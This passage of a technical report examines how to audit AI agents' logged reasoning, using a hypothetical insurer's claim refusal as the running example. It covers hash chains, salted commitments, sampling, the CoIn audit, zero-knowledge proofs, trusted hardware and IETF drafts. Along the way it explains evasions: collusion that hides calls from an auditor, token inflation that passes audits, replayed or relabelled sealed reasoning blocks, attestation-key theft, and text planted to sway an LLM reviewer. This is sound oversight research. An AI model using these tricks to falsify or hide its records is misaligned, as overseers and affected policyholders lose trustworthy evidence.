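Collusion can remove that evidence. When the broker and the provider colluded, a handoff between the harness and the broker contradicted their account, and the auditor rejected all 500 trials. When the harness and the broker hid a call together, no conflicting handoff existed, and the auditor accepted all 500. She also accepted all 500 when all three parties colluded. This matters for the policyholder because the insurer runs the harness and needs only a cooperative broker to hide a call this way. If the insurer deals directly with the provider, the ombudsman depends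 on evidence from the provider, which may not want to give it against a large customer.

### Reasoning missing from a logged step

Even if the log contains every session and every numbered entry, the text of step 5 may leave out something the model wrote. This can happen without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, which accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, SWE-agent dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

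The researchers noticed only because their test system kept its own copy of the traffic between SWE-agent and the model. To measure how well such a copy exposes omissions, they removed one piece of text from each of 30 records and compared the records with the outside copies, using rules they had fixed in advance. The comparison found 29 of the 30 omissions.

A hash chain and a language model reviewer did much worse at detecting omissions. In another test, Dai and colleagues made a different program leave out a model reply in 14 runs while keeping a hash chain over its own record. The chain verified every time because the program computed it after dropping the reply. A language model asked whether the records were faithful rejected 7 of the 14, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

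To check that the insurer's records are complete, someone outside the company would have to keep a copy of the model's replies as they arrived. That copy could contain only what the provider's servers sent. If the insurer rents a model that returns summaries of its reasoning, the two copies will match, and only the provider can check what the summaries left out.

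## Auditing reasoning that stays private

Most of the checks so far require the ombudsman to read the text. An insurer that settles 3,000 claims a day can't show her everything, and it has good reasons to show outsiders as little as possible. It can instead show her part of a record, or sometimes prove something about the record without showing her any of the text. Both methods keep the text private only if strangers can't work it out from the log.

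### Guessing the text behind a hash

Anyone can work out whether a bare hash stands for "approve" or "deny" in at most two guesses, and longer texts aren't much safer when most of the wording is predictable. Suppose the agent ends every refusal with the same sentence except for the policyholder, the amount and the reason. A million policyholders, a thousand amounts and a thousand reasons give 10¹² versions, or about 40 bits of uncertainty. A good graphics card can try ten billion hashes a second, so it can test every version in under two minutes.

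The salted commitment *C* = H(*r* ‖ *m*) stops this because the stranger has to guess the salt *r* as well. A salt of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and the same card would need more than 10⁵⁹ years to try them all.

Each entry needs its own salt. If all six steps about the kitchen floor shared one, opening step 5 would reveal it, and anyone could then guess the shorter steps. To avoid storing thousands of salts a day, the recorder can derive them from a secret key *K*:

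*r*ᵢ = H(*K* ‖ session number ‖ *i*)

The insurer can then hand over one salt without revealing *K* or the other salts. But anyone who steals *K* can test guesses against every entry the insurer has logged.

The insurer has to keep the salt as carefully as the text, because nobody can match the text to *C* without it. A dishonest insurer could therefore block the check by claiming to have lost the salt, which is only 32 bytes long. Depositing a copy of the salt with the ombudsman or a notary at the time of logging would prevent this. The policyholder would be a poor choice to hold the copy if the text is to stay private from her, because with the salt she could again work out in two guesses whether a step is "approve" or "deny".

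### What the log still reveals

A commitment is 32 bytes long whether it covers one word or a whole book, but readers of the log can still count the entries and see when they arrived. If an insurer's log records four entries for a payment and seven for a refusal, a competitor could count the refusals each day without opening any commitments. A long gap between two entries suggests a long reasoning step, and a model name in plain text shows when the insurer switched to a cheaper model.

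In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green tested how much the length of a model's hidden reasoning can give away. He gave a model a secret it was not allowed to reveal, then asked it to do a short calculation if a certain bit of the secret was 0 and a long one if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. In 80 trials, ten for each of eight bits, he used the reasoning length to tell the zeros from the ones. Response time gave a similar signal. Green designed this test to leak, so ordinary claims would leak less clearly.

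Token counts directly reveal the length of the reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows a call to a reasoning model whose usage data lists 2,624 reasoning tokens. If the insurer copies such counts into the log, they belong inside the salted text, along with the model name.

To hide the number of steps, the insurer can give every session the same number of slots, say 32, and fill the unused ones with salted commitments to the word "empty". The ombudsman can have these opened to confirm that they are empty, so she can still check that the session is complete. At 3,000 claims a day, this adds up to about 3 megabytes. Timing is harder to hide. The recorder could send one entry every ten seconds whether or not the agent has written anything, but then a refusal letter that needs a receipt would have to wait its turn.

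### Opening part of a record

Because the recorder commits to each step separately, the insurer can open step 5 by revealing its text, salt and inclusion proof, and keep the other six entries closed. If the recorder also commits to names and addresses separately from the rest of a step, the insurer can leave them out when it opens that step.

The insurer can mislead a reader by choosing which steps to open. Suppose it opens steps 1, 2, 3 and 6, in which the agent notes that the policy excludes slow leaks, that the claimant reports a burst joint, and that the photographs suggest a slow leak, then refuses the claim. All four texts are authentic, but they leave out the plumber's report. The numbering shows that steps 4 and 5 exist, but a reader may not think to ask for them because the argument already seems complete. Committing to smaller pieces makes this problem worse. If every sentence had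 its own commitment, the insurer could quote only the convenient half of a step.

The ombudsman should choose which entries the insurer opens, and the insurer should give a reason for every entry it wants to withhold. In a disputed claim, she can read the whole record and decide what the policyholder gets to see. For undisputed claims, she can open a random sample.

### Random sampling

Suppose a fraction *f* of the insurer's records are bad, for instance because the agent ignored evidence, and the ombudsman opens *k* records at random. Each draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that she finds at least one is

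1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, she misses all of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Opening only 300 of the 93,000 records from March therefore gives her about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of bad records | Chance of finding one in 300 | Records to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost certain | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

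Sampling works well for finding recurring problems but is likely to miss a single incident. If the kitchen floor claim is the only bad record in March, a sample of 300 records has a 0.3% chance of including it.

The insurer must not know which records the ombudsman will draw until it has committed to all of them, or it could falsify the rest. She can wait until the log has published the tree head for March, take the next value *b* from a randomness beacon, and choose the record for draw *j* by computing

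H(*b* ‖ *j*) mod *n*

where *n* is the number of records. The insurer can repeat the calculation and confirm that she didn't pick on it.

A record that the insurer can't open has to count as bad. Otherwise the insurer could hide embarrassing records by discarding their salts. The ombudsman should also draw whole sessions instead of single entries. If 1% of the claims have one bad step among seven entries, opening 300 single entries gives her only a 35% chance of finding one, compared with 95% for 300 whole sessions. If she fails to recognise half of the bad steps she reads, that 95% falls to 78%.

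### CoIn: checking reasoning that the customer can't read

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a Merkle tree with random checks to audit a model provider's hidden reasoning. Providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, and customers must trust the provider's count. A dishonest provider could overstate the count or pad the reasoning with filler.

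CoIn uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An audit works as follows:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for instance, 256 tokens.
2. For each token, it computes an embedding of the token and one of the whole block, using an embedding model that the auditor has chosen. The two together are the token's fingerprint.
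3. It hashes the fingerprints, uses the hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree, and gives the auditor the root.
4. A customer who doubts the bill picks some blocks at random, and about 10% of the tokens in each.
5. The provider sends the fingerprints of these tokens with inclusion proofs, and the auditor checks them against the root.
6. Two small neural networks score how well the tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the final answer.
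7. The auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and adds more until the scores are good enough. If they never are, the provider fails the audit.

The tree is there to catch a provider that overstates the number of tokens, and the relevance scores to catch filler.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, about medicine, mathematics, code and general questions. The better version of CoIn detected 94.7% of inflated records on average when they added three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fabricated. They argue that a provider has little to gain from such small frauds. This is true of a single bill, but an extra tenth on every bill would be worth a lot to a large provider.

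Honest providers can fail the audit, so repeating it may not single out a persistent cheat. On genuine reasoning, the network that compares blocks with the answer was right 87.9% of the time, and the one that compares tokens with their block was right 82.9% of the time. One reason may be that honest reasoning contains dead ends. The researchers showed a language model the blocks that the first network had misjudged, and it also got 36.7% of the genuine ones wrong. An honest provider that fails the audit may then have to disclose the original reasoning it wanted to keep private.

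CoIn also exposes part of the reasoning to the auditor. With 256-token blocks, an audit of an honest record revealed the embeddings of 38% of the blocks on average. To test what an auditor could learn from these embeddings, Sun and colleagues had a language model reconstruct blocks from 100 mathematical records. The reconstructions shared almost no wording with the originals but scored 0.83 out of 1 on BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning. This is weak evidence of a leak, because unrelated English sentences can also score around 0.8 on the raw version of that measure. A leak of meaning would still matter, because the insurer would most want to hide the gist of the reasoning.

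The tree itself may leak more than the embeddings, because the construction that Sun and colleagues describe adds no salt to the leaves. DeepSeek-R1 has about 129,000 different tokens, so an auditor who knows a block's embedding can compute the leaf for every possible token and compare the results with the hashes in an inclusion proof. This immediately reveals the token in the neighbouring leaf. The next hash up covers two tokens, which have 129,000², or about 17 billion, possible combinations. The graphics card from the first example can test them all in under two seconds. Each token that the provider opens could therefore reveal three more. Adding a salt to each leaf would prevent this.

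CoIn needs a trusted third party to see the customer's prompt, the answer and the embeddings. The provider won't give the embeddings to customers, who might be competitors, and the customers can't let the provider pick the embedding model or audit itself. The provider also has to agree to take part.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a cooperating provider can cheat. The root commits the provider to whatever trace it submits, and the provider can run the auditor's tests on that trace first. The researchers padded traces with reused text, inflating the token count by up to 1,469% on average, and the traces still passed. At that rate, a customer who owed $100 would have paid about $1,569. CoIn's 94.7%, by contrast, came from kinds of fraud similar to those in its training data.

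It helps if the auditor chooses the scoring network only after the provider has committed, for the same reason that the ombudsman draws her sample afterwards. In one test by Hoque and colleagues, 73% of fabricated blocks passed without this precaution and at most 28% passed with it. But a relevance score can't show that a model produced a text. If the insurer replaced step 5 with a well-written invention, the invention would probably score better than a real step that led nowhere.

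Some providers may be inflating their bills. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) audited 15 real services using only their responses and found that 7 behaved in a way consistent with token inflation. This doesn't prove fraud, but a hidden token count clearly needs better evidence than the provider's word.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and tells her nothing else. For example, the insurer could prove this about its record:

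"I know a text *m* and a salt *r* such that H(*r* ‖ *m*) = *C*, and *m* does not contain the word 'postcode'."

The insurer's software translates both conditions into a long list of simple equations, finds values that satisfy them, and computes a short proof that it has those values. The ombudsman's software checks the proof against the *C* in the log. Because *C* is part of the statement being proved, the insurer can't base the proof on a cleaner text.

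The insurer does most of the computation. SHA-256 processes a text in pieces of 64 bytes, and each piece takes roughly 25,000 equations. A record of 80 kilobytes has 1,250 pieces, so it takes about 31 million equations, not counting the search for the word. If a powerful server can handle a million equations a second, one proof takes about half a minute. That is fine for a sample of 300, but 3,000 claims a day would take the server almost 26 hours. Hash functions designed for such proofs require much less computation, but the recorder has to use them from the start. Checking a proof can take a fraction of a second.

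A program must also be able to decide the statement exactly. The insurer can prove that a payment was below a limit, or that the agent opened the plumber's report before it refused the claim. It can also prove that a word is absent from the record, but this is of limited use, because an agent can distrust a claimant from "that part of town" without mentioning a postcode. Proving that the reasoning was fair would require a formal definition of fairness, or a proof of a language model's verdict on the record. Proving a model's verdict is possible but slow. zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

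Programmers also make mistakes in the equations. If they leave out a condition, the insurer may be able to prove something false, and the ombudsman's software will accept the proof. The ombudsman therefore needs an expert to read the equations, even though she never needs to read the record.

### A reviewer in protected hardware

A method that takes less computation is to let a program read the record and report only its verdict. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement of which program is running there. The ombudsman and the insurer agree on a reviewing program and note its hash. The program creates a key pair inside the protected area, and the attestation covers the public key. The insurer encrypts the text and the salt with that key. The program decrypts them, checks that they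 match *C*, reviews the text and signs its verdict. The ombudsman checks the attestation and the signature and sees "pass" or "fail".

The program can be a language model, so it can judge questions that nobody can write as equations. It also runs at nearly normal speed. In 2024 benchmarks of Nvidia's H100 processor, protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%.

This approach depends on trusting the hardware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server reads its memory traffic using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations. With an attestation key, an insurer that houses the machine could forge a "pass" for any record. If the ombudsman houses it instead, the insurer has to worry about her staff reading the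 text. Housing the machine in a data centre that neither of them controls is safer for both.

Good hardware doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. A language model that reviews records may reject honest ones, as Dai and colleagues found, and a record could contain a sentence meant to sway the reviewer. The insurer could also run the program on several drafts and commit to the one that passes, so the ombudsman should choose some of her questions after the insurer has committed. She should also limit the number of questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million.

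Both methods start from the text the insurer supplies. Hoque and colleagues note that a protected program that only counts tokens would issue a valid receipt for reasoning the model never produced. To prevent this, the hardware or the proof would have to cover the model's own computation. They describe the overhead of doing so at scale as an open problem.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, an automated review with limited retention that looks for risks visible only across several interactions. OpenAI still promises eligible customers that it won't store their prompts or responses, but says they have to set up storage that they control themselves. OpenAI is developing this review to check its customers for misuse, whereas the ombudsman would need a reviewer that answers her questions.

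### Sealed reasoning from the providers

An insurer that rents its model may already hold an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, in blocks that customers receive and return with their next request. OpenAI offers these blocks to customers who don't want their conversations stored on its servers, and Anthropic's blocks contain the full reasoning. Google sends similar blocks, which its *Thought signatures* describes as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process.

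*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that a message authentication code seals each block. Only the provider can check this code, but the ombudsman can ask the insurer to send the block back to the provider while she watches. What does she learn if the provider's server accepts it?

| Provider | What its servers check | What acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nobody has altered the block | OpenAI's systems made the block |
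| Anthropic | The same and, on the newest models, that the conversation before the block is unchanged | Claude produced the block and, on the newest models, did so in this conversation |
| Google | Tool calls in the current turn carry a signature | Little, because customers can skip the check |

Google's strict check covers only tool calls made since the user's last message. If the model makes several calls in parallel, only the first has a signature. The documentation also gives two placeholder values that customers can use to skip validation, for instance when they import a conversation from another company's model. An accepted conversation may therefore contain steps that Gemini never took.

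In the past, acceptance by OpenAI or Anthropic did not prove that a block came from the session in which it was submitted. Green found that he could replay an unaltered block from one session in another, even from a different account. He concluded that each company probably protected all its customers' reasoning with a single key. An insurer could therefore have taken a genuine block from an unproblematic claim and presented it as the reasoning about the kitchen floor.

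Anthropic has since tied its blocks more closely to their context. On its newest models, a block fails the check if the customer has changed the instructions, the tools or any earlier message. Anthropic says that removing a block from the middle also invalidates every block after it. This is close to a hash chain and has the same weakness, because a customer may still leave out blocks at either end. The rule is new, and for some models it depends on the age of the account, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026.

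Blocks from some of the newest models also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. This is good for privacy, but the ombudsman can no longer test a block from her own account. She needs the insurer's account, the whole conversation, and a model that can still read the block.

The check also doesn't cover the readable summary next to the sealed block. If the insurer asked for no summary, Anthropic ignores any text the insurer later writes into the empty field. The insurer could write its own version of step 5 there, and Anthropic's server would still accept the block. An auditor who sees that text beside a valid "signature" could easily mistake it for Claude's.

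A sealed block is therefore most useful with a commitment from 3 March, which rules out a later swap. If Anthropic's server also accepts the block with its conversation, the ombudsman has good evidence that Claude produced it, even though she can't read it without Anthropic's help. However, the insurer shouldn't treat the block as safe to publish, because *Stealing Reasoning Traces* shows that hidden reasoning can be recovered.

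### Deleting the text and keeping the hash

The policyholder may eventually want her data erased. The insurer can't remove *C* from an append-only log without breaking every later root, so it destroys the text and the salt and leaves the 32-byte *C* in place. Nobody can open *C* after that, but the proofs for all other entries still work.

For this to work, the insurer has to destroy every copy, including backups and any salt deposited with a notary. If it deletes the text but keeps the salt, anybody who has the salt can again recover the short steps by guessing. If the salts are derived from one key *K*, the insurer can recompute the salt for this claim as long as *K* exists, and destroying *K* would make every other record harder to open. Using a separate key for each claim avoids this. The insurer also has to delete the provider's sealed blocks, which the provider may still be able to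 decrypt.

Under EU law, the remaining hash is personal data if someone could still link it to the policyholder by means they are reasonably likely to use. Draft guidelines on blockchain, issued in April 2025 by the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, generally treat hashed personal data as still personal. The French regulator, CNIL, was more accommodating of salted or keyed hashes in 2018. It said that destroying the secret value comes close to erasure, but did not call it erasure in the strict sense. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the person.

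The insurer therefore has a good argument that *C* stops being personal data once the text and the salt are deleted, but a regulator may disagree. The argument is weaker if the log uses slot labels, because anyone who still has a letter with the claim reference can compute the labels and find the entries. The insurer would also have to delete the reference from its own files, and it can't delete the policyholder's letter.

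Deletion also destroys evidence, and the provider may not have kept a copy either. EU law lets a company refuse erasure when it needs the data for a legal claim, but here the policyholder needs the data. The insurer should therefore publish its retention period in advance, keep every record for at least as long as policyholders have to complain, and log each deletion with its date and reason. If the insurer then can't open a record that is still within its retention period, that counts against the insurer.

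## Standards and prototypes for agent records

Common formats would let the ombudsman check every insurer's log with one program instead of different software for each company. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) now has a standard, SCITT, for the log and its receipts. The formats for recording what an agent wrote and did are still proposals, most of them by a single author.

### SCITT

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which generalises Certificate Transparency so that companies can log signed statements about any product. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the first of the IETF's two levels of standard. It represents the consensus of the IETF community. The paper's examples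 come from software, such as lists of components and results of security scans, but the architecture works for any content.

To register the record of the kitchen floor claim, the insurer and the log would do the following:

1. The insurer, as the issuer, hashes the record with a salt and puts the hash in a statement.
2. It adds its own name and a subject, which identifies what the statement is about, and signs the result.
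3. It sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs the log.
4. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
5. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof and its own signature.
6. The insurer stores the receipt with the statement, and the ombudsman can later check both offline.

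In the RFC's example, the receipt comes from a log with eight entries, so the proof contains three hashes, or 96 bytes. A service must register a statement before releasing its receipt, so the receipt is a stronger guarantee than the ones the original certificate logs issued, which were only promises to add an entry later.

The service must also log its own registration policy, so in June the ombudsman can look up the rules that applied in March and repeat the service's checks. The service may consider what is already in the log when it decides whether to accept a statement, so a policy could limit each reasoning step to one slot. The statement's subject would then be the slot label, which doesn't reveal the policyholder's name.

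RFC 9943 requires every service to show all readers the same history. A service may do this with trusted hardware, a consensus protocol or cryptographic proofs. Its receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. The ombudsman still has to ask how anyone would detect a particular service showing different histories to different readers.

She also can't infer from registration that a statement is true or that the insurer registered everything. She can use the subject to collect all the registered statements about one claim, but not those the insurer never sent. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in the RFC that transparency doesn't stop issuers from being dishonest, but holds them accountable.

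### Five proposals for agents

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. It expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and it carries a warning to cite it only as "work in progress". If a working group adopts a draft, "ietf" replaces the author's name in the document's name. The five drafts below still have their authors' names in the document names. Three have "Standards Track" on the first page, which is only the status their authors hope for.

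The broadest of the five is *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, the format described at the start of this report. In slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, Birkholz and colleagues said that the IETF had no standard for such records and that they wanted to fill this gap. The current version, dated 31 August 2026, replaced one that had expired two days earlier. A record covers a whole session and has five kinds of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events.

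A reasoning entry has a text field and an optional field for encrypted reasoning. In the February version, Birkholz and colleagues allow the text to be an empty string when the provider supplies only an encrypted block. A valid record of the kitchen floor claim could therefore contain the photographs, the plumber's report, an encrypted block that nobody at the insurer can read, and the refusal.

*NHE Reasoning-Audit Log* (Ruvalcaba, 2026) describes a hash chain in which each entry contains the model's name, the number of tokens and bytes in the reasoning, and a hash of the reasoning. NHE stands for "non-human entity", Ruvalcaba's term for an agent. The insurer can later delete the reasoning text without breaking the chain. An auditor without access to the text could still learn, for example, that a certain model wrote 400 tokens before the refusal. She could also choose which sessions to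 open by looking for large decisions that followed very little reasoning. But the insurer's recorder supplies these counts, and the chain only prevents later changes to them.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026, updated 19 August) describes an audit trail with one record for each event and a hash chain for each session. The record for a decision has optional fields for a hash of the reasoning, a confidence score and the number of alternatives the agent considered.

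*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies SCITT to "material actions", which include payments, contracts and decisions that affect a person's rights or interests. Refusing a claim would qualify. Each action gets one record, which can include a hash of the reasoning behind it. If the insurer hashed all six steps together, it couldn't prove what step 5 contained without revealing the other five. The draft expires on 15 October 2026 unless Emirdag renews it.

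AGTP-LOG is a log for the Agent Transfer Protocol, a proposed protocol for agent communication. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) requires entries only when a platform creates, suspends, reinstates, deprecates or revokes an agent. Such a log could show that the insurer's agent was active on 3 March, but it would contain nothing about the plumber's report.

An insurer could follow any of these drafts without keeping a single readable line of reasoning.

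### Hashes that strangers can guess

Ruvalcaba specifies a hash of the reasoning but no salt, so anyone who sees the entry can test guesses about short or predictable texts. The byte count makes this easier. "Approve" is seven bytes and "deny" is four, so a reader can tell them apart without computing a hash. Deleting the text doesn't prevent this guessing, because the hash and the byte count stay in the chain and there is no salt to destroy.

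Sharif also uses plain hashes for reasoning, inputs and tool parameters. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and recommends keeping a hash of the full content after the content is deleted. Sharif writes that nobody can recover the original from this hash. That is true of a long, unpredictable text, but if only the amount on a claim form is unknown, someone can find it by hashing the form with each possible amount and comparing the results.

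The problem is worse in Emirdag's draft, where the operator replaces sensitive fields with "redaction receipts" that contain a plain hash of the original value. A phone number with nine unknown digits has a billion possible values, so a graphics card that tests ten billion hashes a second would find it within a tenth of a second. To protect the most sensitive records, Emirdag requires at least one redaction receipt in every record of a payment, a credit decision or access to regulated data, which puts guessable hashes in those records.

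A salted commitment is also 32 bytes long, so it would fit in the same fields. But the drafts would have to specify the salting, because a checker who didn't know about the salt would compute a different hash and conclude that someone had changed the record.

### Before or after the refusal

The insurer should commit to the six steps before the agent sends the letter, but most of these drafts allow it to wait. Birkholz and colleagues let a recorder that builds its record during a conversation wait to sign until the end or a defined checkpoint. Without a checkpoint before the refusal, the insurer could rewrite step 5 after the agent sends the letter.

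Under Emirdag's rules, the main timestamp records when the action was complete, and the log rejects a record that arrives more than 300 seconds after the insurer captured it. If the letter left at 12:00:06, a claims manager would have almost five minutes to improve the recorded reasoning. She could take longer by entering a later capture time, which comes from the insurer's own clock.

Sharif addresses this problem most directly. It requires a high-risk system to make one record before it sends a message, moves money or changes anything else outside itself, and another afterwards. A label on each record shows whether it was written before, during or after the action. Sharif added the label because records written afterwards could otherwise pass as proof that a check took place beforehand.

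But the label is only the recorder's claim. In Sharif's example, a payment agent checks a customer against sanctions lists, and the record of that check is labeled "pre_execution". The same record includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check ran. This is probably a slip in the example, but it shows that the label is weak evidence of when the record was made. A receipt inside the refusal letter would be much better evidence. Sharif makes outside timestamps optional and recommends them only at the two highest of five trust levels.

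### Who could rewrite the log

Ruvalcaba concedes that someone who can rebuild the whole chain can produce a consistent alternative. Anyone who needs to rule this out must sign the chain's latest hash or anchor it externally. Only anchoring is enough for the policyholder, because the insurer holds the signing key.

For agents at the upper trust levels, Sharif recommends a recorder that is independent of the agent, such as a gateway that its traffic passes through, and argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. However, the insurer's own gateway would also meet this definition, and the insurer has a strong incentive to omit or alter records. The argument may hold for a gateway run by another company. Sharif also suggests that somebody other than the agent's operator should run the append-only storage, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, though the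 policyholder would have much more reason to trust the auditor.

Emirdag has the strictest rule about who may keep the log. The keeper, called the evidence custodian, must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. Emirdag says the guarantees are void if one company is both operator and custodian. If the two collude, someone who relies only on the custodian's receipts can't detect it. Outside witnesses could make such collusion harder, but the draft doesn't require them. A custodian that the insurer pays also has some interest in pleasing that insurer.

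This draft also uses a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree. Emirdag claims that a link in the custodian's receipt gives the same structural guarantee as an inclusion proof. The link commits to everything before it, but checking an old record against the latest link takes far more data than checking it with a Merkle proof.

Hood uses a Merkle tree. The platform that governs the agent signs every entry, and Hood presents the agent's resulting inability to forge its own audit trail as a structural advantage. However, the same platform also writes the entries and runs the log, and outsiders may not submit anything. If the insurer ran the platform, it would write the entries, sign them and run the log. Hood leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version and acknowledges that a dishonest platform could show different logs to different people.

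Hood's draft also has a more basic problem, which is that two of its rules can't work together as written. An agent's identifier must be the hash of a founding document that contains the log's receipt, but the log will issue that receipt only for an entry that already contains the identifier. The platform would therefore have to know the identifier before it could compute it.

### Missing and deleted entries

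Several of these designs claim to reveal omissions, but they can detect only the omission of entries that the recorder has already made. Emirdag's rules require exactly one record for each material action, and the custodian refuses any record that skips a number. If the insurer never records an action, the next record gets the number the missing record would have had, so the custodian sees no gap.

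Ruvalcaba says that the NHE chain makes omissions detectable. This is true for an entry missing from the middle, but the format has no closing record, so the insurer could drop the latest entries undetected unless an outsider holds the last hash.

Sharif's sessions are closer to the numbered sessions described earlier. Each has an opening record and should have a closing record with a hash over the whole session. A sub-agent that works in parallel gets its own session, and the main agent's record must refer to it. If the insurer hid the session of a sub-agent that had concluded the leak was sudden, the main agent's record would still refer to the missing session.

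Deletion weakens this protection. When privacy law requires a record to be erased, the insurer replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, and checkers accept the resulting break in the chain. The next record commits to that hash, but nothing commits to the rest of the tombstone, so the insurer could delete the record of step 5 and claim in the tombstone that it was a routine tool call. The ombudsman should therefore count every tombstone as a missing entry and look for an independent record of the erasure request.

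Slides on a format called vCon, published by the IETF for its 126th meeting, propose removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keeping the rest of the trace. A reader of such a trace would need to know that the entry had existed.

The table compares the five drafts with SCITT and with Zhang's *Right to History* prototype for personal computers.

| Design | What it captures | Who records | Structure | Outside check | Protection of the text | Completeness claim |
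|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT | Any signed statement | The issuer | The service's choice, such as a tree | A transparency service, with witnesses left open | A hash or encryption, if the issuer chooses | Every registered statement on a subject |
| Conversation records | Messages, tools, reasoning, events | A recording tool, possibly the agent | One signed record per session | Optional SCITT receipt | Access controls, with some reasoning encrypted | None for an agent that records itself |
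| NHE log | Reasoning and actions | Software at the model and tool boundaries | Chain per agent | Optional anchor | Hash, no salt specified | Omissions detectable |
| Agent Audit Trail | Decisions, tools, errors and other events | The agent or a gateway | Chain per session | Optional timestamps | Hash, no salt specified | No gaps within a session |
| SCITT agent profile | Material actions | The operator | Chain per agent | Independent custodian | Hash, no salt specified | Gaps in numbering detectable |
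| AGTP-LOG | Changes to an agent's status | The governing platform | Merkle tree | Witnesses planned | None, entries are public | The agent can't omit its own events |
| Right to History | Actions on a personal computer | The system's committer | Merkle tree | None against an administrator who rebuilds the tree | Hash of each action's data | Actions that reach the committer |

### Speed, size and cost

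Computing time is not an obstacle to any of these designs. Sharif gives rough figures for ordinary hardware: 0.1 milliseconds to put a record into its standard form, 0.01 milliseconds to hash it, and 1 to 2 milliseconds to sign it. The draft doesn't include a measurement method, but the figures are plausible. The kitchen floor claim would need about ten records (two to open and close the session, six for the steps and two for the refusal), so logging it would take about 20 milliseconds.

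Outside timestamps take longer because each request travels over the network. Sharif estimates 50 to 200 milliseconds per request, or up to two seconds for ten records. The insurer could save time by getting only two timestamps, one for the reasoning before the letter goes out and one for the closing record.

Zhang measured a working prototype that took less than 1.3 milliseconds for the median action and handled about 400 actions a second. Zhang also attacked the prototype to test its five security rules, which all held.

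Sharif's records also take little storage. Each is 800 to 2,000 bytes with the optional fields, so 3,000 claims a day would produce 24 to 60 megabytes of records. The reasoning itself, at 80 kilobytes a claim, would take 240 megabytes.

Brömme gives no measured cost for blockchain anchoring. The price depends mainly on how often the insurer anchors, because one Merkle root can cover any number of records. If a transaction costs $5, anchoring one root a day would cost less than a fifth of a cent per claim, while anchoring each claim separately would cost $15,000 a day. With daily anchoring, the day's records have no anchor until the evening, so the insurer would still need receipts or timestamps before its letters go out.

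### What EU law requires

These drafts discuss the EU's AI Act more than any other law. Its Articles 12, 19 and 26 deal with logs, but only for high-risk AI systems.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, spot substantial changes to a system and monitor its operation. The Act lists the required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

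Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls, and other laws can set a different period. In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An insurer that builds an agent around a rented model could therefore be both. The company that rents out the model may hold the hidden chain of thought, but these articles don't require it to keep that text if it supplies only the model.

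None of the three articles mentions hashes, signatures, tamper evidence or a model's reasoning. Hood claims that Article 12 requires "cryptographically verifiable provenance", and Emirdag describes the article as concerning tamper-resistant logging, but neither phrase appears in it. The February version of Birkholz and colleagues' draft lists sources that require protection against tampering, and the AI Act isn't among them. A regulator could still argue that a log anyone can edit doesn't provide the traceability that Article 12 demands. It could also argue that the log must include reasoning if nobody could identify a system's risks without it.

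The drafts' compliance tables are unreliable on the law. Sharif writes that Article 12 requires logging to follow recognised standards or common specifications, but that rule was in the European Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the final article. Birkholz and colleagues cite Article 19 for the authorities' right to demand logs, but that right is in Article 21.

The clearest request for records of reasoning comes from the payment card industry. Birkholz and colleagues quote the industry's AI guidance, which says that logs should "where possible" be sufficient to audit the prompts and the reasoning process that led to an output. A company that rents a model with hidden reasoning could say this isn't possible.

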